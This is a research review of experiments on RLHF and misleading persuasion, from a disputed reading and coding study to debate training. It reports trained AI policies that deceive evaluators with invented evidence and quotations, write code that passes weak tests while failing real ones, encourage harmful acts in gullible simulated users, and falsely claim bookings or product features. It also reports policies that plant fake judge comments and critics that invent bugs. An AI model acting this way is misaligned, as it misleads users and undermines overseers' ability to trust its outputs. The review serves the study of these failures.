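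Evaluators' written explanations suggest how the answers misled them. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The starting policy also invented evidence, but evaluators found some of it irrelevant or nonsensical, and one of its arguments defended option A before ending in favour of B. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own few tests. One program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the official ones.

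Wen and colleagues also tried to detect these wrong programs with a probe. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. A penalty like the one Papadatos and Freedman applied depends on a working probe, and a probe that detects deliberately trained flaws may miss those that training produces unintentionally.

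### A control trained on correctness

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on the true reward. The reading policy earned reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming policy only for passing every official test. Evaluators then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards.

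For programming, this is fairly strong evidence that the reward was at fault. The true reward and the two-test rule both score the program itself and differ mainly in how thoroughly they check it. Under the thorough check, evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

The reading control is harder to interpret. Its reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not directly reward or penalize the argument. Wen and colleagues say that the arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. The control therefore both made the reward accurate and stopped rewarding good arguments. A starting policy that contradicts itself will fool more people once any training teaches it to argue coherently, because its mistakes were easy to spot before. To separate growing fluency from the exploitation of evaluators' weaknesses,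 the team would have needed a policy rewarded for arguing well for the correct option.

### What the code withheld

Chandna and colleagues meant to build on the study. When they ran its code on the reading task with the general reward model, the learned reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. The fine-tuned starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

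They suspected the way the code prepared the stories, because it cut them to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to settle its question, and it rated about 86 to 88 per cent as insufficient. These ratings come from a single model, though it chose the correct option for 92 to 95 per cent of questions when it had the full story.

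By a rough calculation, the policy had little room to improve. If it answered perfectly when the shortened story was sufficient, in about 13 per cent of cases, and guessed otherwise, its accuracy would be 13 + 87/2, or about 56 per cent. Partial clues could raise that figure, since GPT-4o was checking only for stories that settled the question unambiguously. Still, a policy that starts near 52 per cent and can hardly exceed 56 will show little gain in correctness under any reward. Wen and colleagues report that accuracy rose in the control too, which complicates this a little. If they used the same shortened stories there, either the policy found some usable clues or the gain was small.

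The second problem is that neither reward model saw any of the story while scoring the policy's answers. The task-specific one had not seen the stories during training either, so it could learn what a persuasive argument looks like but could not check a quotation against its source. A policy that always answers B and invents supporting quotations would lose no reward for doing so.

Chandna and colleagues overstate slightly when they object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, with no passage. But the same table leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take its omission from the reward model's inputs for shorthand. The main text doesn't discuss the missing passage or the shortening,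 and calls the training a standard pipeline.

The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. The code limited problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens each. Chandna and colleagues report that this cut off about 35 per cent of the descriptions in their summary, but roughly 30 per cent in their detailed analysis. They suggest that the limit on output may have encouraged denser programs, which are harder for people to read, but they did not rerun the training to test this.

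### Repairing one setting and restoring its fault

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot accept texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote both models' instructions so that quotations would be marked to show whether they matched the story word for word.

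In the repaired version, the learned reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent, although an appendix describing the training curves gives 36 to 70 per cent. The lower starting figure may be due to unfinished responses, which became more common early in training while the policy learned the new format.

They had changed the model and the instructions as well as the information, so they ran an ablation, a version of the experiment that removes one change to see its effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but, as in the original, gave the policy shortened stories and the reward model none.

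| Version | Model and instructions | Story | Accuracy | Learned reward rises as accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, original | Shortened or withheld | About 52% to 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, revised | Shortened or withheld | Near chance | No |
| Repair | Llama 3.1, revised | Full | 49% to 72% | No |

The last two rows differ only in the story, so they show that the policy needed it to become accurate. But the first two rows both lack the full story, and reward hacking in the original form appeared in only one of them, so the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove it. This ablation contradicts Chandna and colleagues' summary, which says the hacking was "entirely due" to the two information problems. They later say, more carefully, that the original result is fragile if a newer model or somewhat more realistic instructions can make it disappear.

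The quotation marks could be part of the explanation. They seem to have stayed in place during the ablation. If so, the reward model could still detect an invented quotation without access to the story, and the ablation would then have restored only part of the original fault. Training Llama 3.1 with the original instructions would help settle this, but Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget. Each run occupied about eight high-end graphics processors for three days, and they could do only one run at a time.

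The interpretation of the ablation also depends heavily on how hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues define it as a rise in learned reward with a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues look for a rise in human approval out of proportion to any gain in correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. If the learned reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was learning to score higher with its reward model without answering better. The same incentive would then be at work even without the original experiment's two-point drop in accuracy, which is small enough that it could easily be noise.

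### Whether the missing information was realistic

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, because realistic human evaluation also involves truncation and limited information. The first author, Jiaxin Wen, told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that developers of a real assistant would treat both problems as bugs.

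Wen's defence is partly convincing for the reward model. Annotators who see only part of a long source can't penalise errors outside their view, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts will miss the same errors. The team can also fairly say that nobody intended the policy to mislead people, since a flawed reward isn't an instruction to deceive.

But the evaluators in this experiment did have the passage, if only for three minutes, while the reward model saw none of it. The defence also doesn't fit the policy. An assistant may well be asked about a document it can't see in full, but it should usually say so. This policy had to choose A or B, and it earned no reward for admitting that the text was missing. It may have misled people unintentionally, as Wen and colleagues maintain, but an unusual training set-up contributed.

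Chandna and colleagues accept the general theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly the incentive operates in standard training on annotators' judgements.

### Which findings still stand

The human results are still valid for the policies that people judged. Even with the shortened stories, evaluators approved more wrong answers after training. The shortening also doesn't explain why arguments tuned to a reward model without the story persuaded people who had it. Training didn't use the human verdicts, so the qualities that raised the reward model's scores must have overlapped with those that won approval from people under time pressure.

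We can't conclude from the reading results that standard RLHF produces this effect, or estimate the effect's size. Nor can we tell whether the reward models copied their original evaluators badly. The general reward model may have predicted Chatbot Arena visitors' choices very well, but those visitors were judging answers to their own prompts and were never asked whether an argument fitted a story they couldn't read. The fault is that the designers didn't give the reward model the story, and fitting the same model to more Chatbot Arena comparisons would not have supplied it.

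The programming result is the study's best evidence for an approval gap. The policy saw most problem descriptions in full, and the researchers designed the learned reward to copy a shortcut that real evaluators took. Training with that reward produced programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The control shows that more thorough tests can correct the incentive if the developer has them. However, the result comes from ten evaluators and a rule written by the researchers, and the length limits may have contributed to it.

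The repair has a large gap of its own, because Chandna and colleagues had no people judge the new policy. We therefore don't know whether it became more persuasive when wrong, which can happen even as accuracy improves. Suppose evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original experiment. With accuracy at 49 per cent before training and 72 per cent after it, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24 to 20 per cent. Users would be better off overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch. The repair also covers only one of the three settings, leaving the task-specific reward and the programming task untested.

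Nobody appears to have repeated the human study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in a different RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80 per cent of responses earned the evaluator's top rating, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). This supports the view that approval and misleading language can rise together. However, the experiment measures features of the text, not whether people with the facts in front of them reach wrong conclusions, so it is no substitute for a replication.

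### What a clean test would need

A clean test would give the policy everything it needs to answer correctly and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Researchers would train the reward model on judgments from people who evaluated the same kind of answer under a fixed time limit, and give it exactly the material those people saw. New evaluators would then judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. As in the original study, the researchers would compare approval on questions that both policies got wrong, so that a gain in accuracy couldn't hide a rise in persuasiveness. They would also need several training runs, since a single policy may learn an odd pattern such as always answering B.

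The researchers could then change one thing at a time, keeping the language model and the instructions the same. First, they could withhold the story from the reward model but not from the evaluators. If approval of wrong answers rose only when the reward model lacked the story, the remedy would be to give it better inputs. Second, they could give the story to both, but allow the evaluators who supply the training verdicts either three minutes or unlimited time. If wrong answers became more convincing only with the three-minute verdicts, a more faithful reward model would not help, and the developer would have to give evaluators more time or better ways to check.

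## Experiments that change who gives feedback and when

Users rating their own conversations may dislike being corrected, especially about something they have already said or done. An annotator rating a stranger's conversation has little stake in whether the assistant takes the stranger's side. Having annotators do the rating instead could therefore weaken the incentive to please.

Annotators also apply standards that other people set. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that InstructGPT's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a chat room and, when choosing annotators, used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. Such screening removes eccentric raters but does not remove errors that everyone shares, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue can result from shared working conditions.

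An annotator judging a reply to an upset user may misread what the user felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with labels from other people and from language models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45. The study did not ask anyone to rate replies.

The model also has more information about its judge when feedback comes from users than when it comes from annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer. Training can then reward only the tricks that work on annotators on average. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so training on their feedback can reward a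 different trick for each kind of user.

### The prompt-author conjecture

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The conjecture rests on raters' tendency to favour answers that match their own beliefs. A user who states a misconception always holds it when judging the replies, while an independent rater shares it only some of the time.

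As an invented example, suppose raters who hold the false belief pick the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and other raters pick it 30 per cent of the time. If authors do the judging, agreement wins 80 per cent of mixed pairs. If strangers judge and one in five shares the belief, it wins 40 per cent. With the 30 per cent start and pressure of 5 from the earlier worked example, the policy trained on authors' judgments would end up agreeing almost always, and the one trained on strangers' judgments about 5 per cent of the time. But if half the strangers share the belief, agreement wins 55 per cent of pairs and the policy ends up agreeing 54 per cent of the time. Independent raters therefore protect well against a misconception only when few of them share it.

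Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with ready-made public reward models, which can't separate the two kinds of labelling. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in the hh-rlhf comparisons, which, as Williams and colleagues note, come from annotators who had chatted with the models themselves. That is close to the situation in the conjecture, but nobody collected independent judgements of the same pairs.

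A good test would compare authors with two groups of strangers, one that shares the author's belief and one that doesn't. If authors favoured agreement more than like-minded strangers did, the cause would be their personal stake, and almost any outside rater would help. If both favoured agreement equally, the cause would be the belief, and the developer would need better-informed raters.

### Adding real users' reactions to annotators' judgements

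*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the nearest experiment with real users. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji, or Love reaction, from users. It then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements.

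In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the middle weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent and the highest weight raised it by 28 per cent. Both increases are relative. Users leave Love reactions on about one message in a thousand, so the 28 per cent increase is roughly three extra reactions per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness scores fell more at the highest weight than at the middle one, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although both scores fell for the version that gained 28 per cent.

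The reward model reflected its users' approval well by at least one measure. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal, so the approval gap here came directly from the users. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, with little benefit, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

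Harder optimisation produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The source of the fault is less clear here. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so the reward model may have learned to score farewells highly even though they weren't what pleased people. The 0.95 correlation doesn't rule this out, since none of those ten versions had been trained against the heart reward.

Annotators' judgements were used throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of adding user feedback, not of replacing annotators with users. The two groups also gave different kinds of feedback, since annotators compared pairs of messages while users could choose whether to react to single ones. The users who reacted may also differ from those who didn't. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant said they seldom gave chatbots feedback, and others found it hard to explain why an answer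 was wrong. A reward model trained on heart reactions therefore learns little about errors that users noticed but didn't report, and nothing about those they missed.

### Simulated users who are easily influenced

Williams and colleagues studied a harsher version of the problem in 2024, using simulated users and small open models. The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the team marked the best-rated sixteenth as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, then generated new conversations with it.

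No reward model stood between the simulated user and the policy, so whatever went wrong came from the feedback. The team built four tasks.

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to succeed, since users couldn't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
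| Advice on a risky action | Advice followed by a pleasant experience of the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The changes appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

It is implausible that everyone would reward encouragement to steal, so the team then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Short profiles described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating almost everyone else properly.

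Arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a gullible user and loses one point with anyone else. If the policy can't tell users apart, harmful replies raise its average reward only when more than half of users are gullible. If it can, it gains by giving harmful replies only to gullible users, however few there are. The cue that identifies them can be arbitrary, and in one variant a liking for red or blue was enough. When the opening messages were identical and the policy had to work out the user's type from later turns, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

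The team tried two safeguards, and both worked less well than they had hoped. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy task, yet the policy scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting such harm, since the policy that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same on them as the original model.

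The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. It worked moderately well in some tasks. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage users from booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had been told that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through. Adding a second evaluator shifted the incentive toward behaviour that neither evaluator penalised.

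Experiments with simulated users can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how strongly. The researchers wrote the weakness into the simulation, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They showed that training can find such a weakness even when only a small group of users has it. They had no comparison group trained on annotators' feedback, so their claim that users are easier to exploit than annotators rests on the argument about information. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from people, but its reading experiment has since proved hard to interpret.

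### Judging the advice after the purchase

Asking people to judge advice later may help if they approve of bad advice only because they can't yet see its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. For example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop has three televisions, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot can see a table of these details, with some features left unspecified, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

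The language model Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, who talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides in each case which television to buy, if any. Under immediate feedback, the customer then says which shop gave better service. Under partial hindsight, as Liang and colleagues call it, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the required feature. Under oracle hindsight, the customer first learns everything. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train small Llama models with PPO or DPO.

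True usefulness is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best result is 1. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Method and feedback | Satisfaction | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
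| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A score of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed features that the products lacked. Hindsight feedback removed most of that incentive under both learning methods. One of them, DPO, has no separate reward model, so the problem there can't come from a faulty one. Still, a score of 0.18 is only slightly better than buying nothing.

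Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each person had one set of requirements and rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met them. Buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
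| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference training. People judging on the spot rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a reward model that copied those ratings perfectly would not have favoured the honest one. Asking people to rate twice doesn't explain the later difference, since the second chatbot's ratings hardly changed.

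These people tested the finished chatbots but gave none of the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging but a small sample. The shoppers also had no opinion of their own to defend. They approved of bad advice because they lacked a fact, which they learned in hindsight. People who like affirming answers about a personal quarrel may never learn the fact that would change their minds.

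The experiment also doesn't show that delay itself helps. Hindsight changes both what evaluators know and when they judge, and a customer who could read the product table during the chat might give equally good feedback. To separate these effects, researchers would need a group that waits without learning anything new.

### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues simulated consequences because real ones can be slow, costly or dangerous to wait for. Their central argument is that evaluators giving immediate feedback predict the outcome themselves, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction, whereas hindsight feedback takes the prediction from a separate simulation. If the simulator never sees the conversation, a false claim about 8K resolution can't make the simulated purchase turn out better, so the policy isn't rewarded for making it.

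In a test of a weaker simulator, the small model being trained predicted the outcomes itself. With PPO, true usefulness was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. Moderate inaccuracy in the simulator therefore reduced usefulness only slightly in this shopping experiment.

Even a simulator that doesn't read the conversation can be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose television X suits half of the customers who buy it, but the simulator predicts 90 per cent, while television Y suits 80 per cent, as the simulator predicts. Hindsight feedback will then favour a chatbot that steers people toward X. The chatbot doesn't have to influence the simulator's predictions, because it can influence which product the customer buys and therefore which prediction affects its reward. The independence that Liang and colleagues rely on removes the reward for distorting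 the forecast, but leaves a reward for recommending whatever the forecast overrates. A developer can check a shopping simulator against a product table, but there is no such table for career or medical advice.

Feedback based on real outcomes can also be incomplete. In one example from the paper, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and got the adjustable racks, so the feedback did not reveal that the cheaper machine had them too. The purchase still scores 0.81 under the paper's formula. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may encourage a chatbot to withhold information in this way.

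They also derive a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by stopping early. If the evaluator sees the first N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and the r terms are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The guarantee improves quickly, but ten steps may be far too few when harm builds up slowly. It also assumes that the evaluator sees what really happened.

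### Time, instructions and the reading of reactions

Few experiments keep the learning method fixed and change only the evaluators, their instructions or the moment of judgement. Some recent work at least measures how much judgements change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (73.9 against 58.6 per cent).

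Ordinary inconsistency could produce that result. A rater who picks a favourite four times in five on each occasion would repeat the choice 68 per cent of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a more worrying explanation, which is that annotators make up their judgements of unfamiliar cases on the spot, influenced by time pressure and the form of the question. Keeping only the strong preferences, as the first team did for its tests, makes the labels more repeatable, but it doesn't show whether people felt strongly because the answer was right or because it was agreeable.

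Changing the instructions alone seems unreliable. After Gemma's choices rewarded sycophancy under a constitution that discourages it, Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version of the reward in which undesirable traits could never have a positive weight. This moves the decision about which traits can be rewarded from the evaluator to the developer who labels them.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although its users are simulated. A small language model learned each night from the day's attempts at tasks. In one condition it was told which attempts had succeeded, and in another it had to infer success from users' reactions. The users were fairly realistic, and some thanked the model warmly for its effort even though they left with the problem unsolved. After 14 days, the runs with known outcomes averaged 62 on a daily exam. Of the five runs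 that relied on reactions, two scored 55 and 57. The other three had counted one to three of these failures as successes on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. Two of five runs still collapsed when the model had to wait for at least five lessons before learning from them.

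## Experiments that assist or replace the human evaluator

The simulated shop's customers stopped approving of bad advice once they learned a missing fact. A developer can also try to supply such facts while the evaluator is judging, by having a second model look for errors, or can replace the evaluator with a model or a program. Many studies have measured whether these methods make judgements more accurate, but far fewer have trained a policy on the improved judgements and checked whether it still learns to please the evaluator.

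### Critics that point out errors

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. In the running example, it might write that 10 per cent of 240 is 24 and 5 per cent is 12, which makes 36. An annotator who would not have worked out the sum can check that line in seconds. Critics are meant to remove the reward for errors that evaluators overlook, which works only if faults are easier to check than to find.

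Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate human criticisms of short summaries. One criticism was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone, and the gain was similar for flaws that a writer had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the researchers found no clear sign that a model's ability to explain flaws was catching up with its ability to detect them. A critic may therefore fail to mention a flaw that it can recognise.

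OpenAI applied the idea to the kind of data that trained ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered program. They fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train a critic, CriticGPT. The contractors could judge critiques against the known bugs, and critics trained without these bugs did much worse. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

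CriticGPT was also trained with RLHF, so it has an incentive to please its evaluators by reporting faults that sound real. It invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. The critics that caught the most real bugs also tended to invent the most. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs.

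McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for "flawless" answers reviewed without critiques. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all the answers, 24 per cent of them would be 6 per cent of the whole, the same rate as without critiques. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive, whether or not it was correct.

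Neither project trained an assistant on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, and they point out that a critic could introduce a consistent bias of its own. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the benefits of people and AI working together depend heavily on the task. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) does include training, but it gives the critiques to the policy instead of the evaluator. A weaker model criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model learned from the better critiques. Its scores rose on tests of instruction following and graduate-level science, but neither test measures deference to a mistaken user.

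### Debate before a less informed judge

Debate gives the evaluator two opposing advisers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the source of the disputed reading task. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different options over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a tool marked which quotations matched the story word for word. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one option, which was wrong half the time, and answered the judge's questions.

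| Help the judge received | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The team then optimised the arguments for approval, using best-of-N to pick those a model judge was most likely to accept. AI judges became less accurate as lone advisers, with no opponent, grew more persuasive. They became somewhat more accurate when debaters grew more persuasive, because the debater with the correct option gained more from the extra skill.

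This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Each question had one right answer out of two, one debater always defended it, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. When raters compare two answers that both go along with a false belief, there may be no one arguing for the truth. Khan and colleagues also selected arguments from fixed models and did not train a policy.

Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when AI models did the persuading than when people did. When listeners had little confidence in their initial answer, models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. No opponent replied in those conversations, so the result applies more directly to a lone adviser than to a debate. But it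 suggests that a judge who knows little about the subject would have to rely heavily on the opponent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal came closer to training by using debate to produce labels for a reward. Debate failed with two of the five pairs of models, and most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. They caution that a policy trained on better labels won't necessarily improve.

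### Training a policy through debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model is the evaluator. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the policy and kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The task was competition mathematics, so they could measure true correctness without using it in the reward.

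In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the same policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. A solver that answered 38 in the running example could no longer rely on a confident explanation, because the critic would gain by showing that 5 per cent of 240 is 12, not 14.

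Without the critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so in about 90 per cent of solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and the policy largely held its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a policy rewarded by an automatic answer checker, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. Holding the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

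Some of that stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning doesn't readily explain the higher peak. A further experiment also suggests that the debate itself helped. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the judge stayed more accurate if the debate included a rebuttal from the solver.

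In early runs with no length limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When facing the weakened judge, their own critic also invented quotations and put its claims in capitals. Under one version of the instructions in the main runs, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for rejections and learned to attack correct solutions anyway.

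Reward hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions, the usual format for human feedback, than when it judged one at a time. A critic trained to lead the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. It is evidently hard to convince a weak judge of a truth that it can't work out for itself.

This is the most direct evidence in this group that a change in oversight can alter what a policy learns. It does not cover sycophancy, since the problems had no user with an opinion to flatter. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sycophantic arguments from sound ones. Debate might still help with personal advice, though none of these debate experiments tested that. The agreeable answers Cheng and colleagues studied tended to leave out the other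 person in a quarrel, and a critic could supply that person's side.

### Written principles and AI judges

Replacing the human evaluator with a model saves money, removes the evaluator's personal stake, and lets the developer write down what to reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) established the method. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and the developer uses its choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. The paper used AI comparisons for harmlessness but kept human ones for helpfulness, so the human preference for agreeable answers could still influence the reward model.

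Suppose the judge's principle is to prefer the answer that corrects the user's mistakes. The judge should then choose 36 over 38. But it has to detect the mistake to do this, and the policy is rewarded for satisfying the judge's interpretation of the principle.

Developers still use written rules in training. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to be as helpful as possible within a written safety policy, and reports that they were both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse unsafe requests. But a safety policy mainly restricts harmful content, so flattery, such as praising a weak poem, would break few of its rules.

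Several studies show that AI judges share human weaknesses. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. They had a model rewrite the worse answer to add one irrelevant feature, such as flattery, and rewrite the better answer to remove it. A stronger model discarded pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. The last two judges are reward models.

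| Judge | Agreement or flattery | Length | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.7% | 66.0% | 35.3% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Prometheus-7B, trained to judge | 45.4% | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B | 13.7% | 15.5% | 6.3% |
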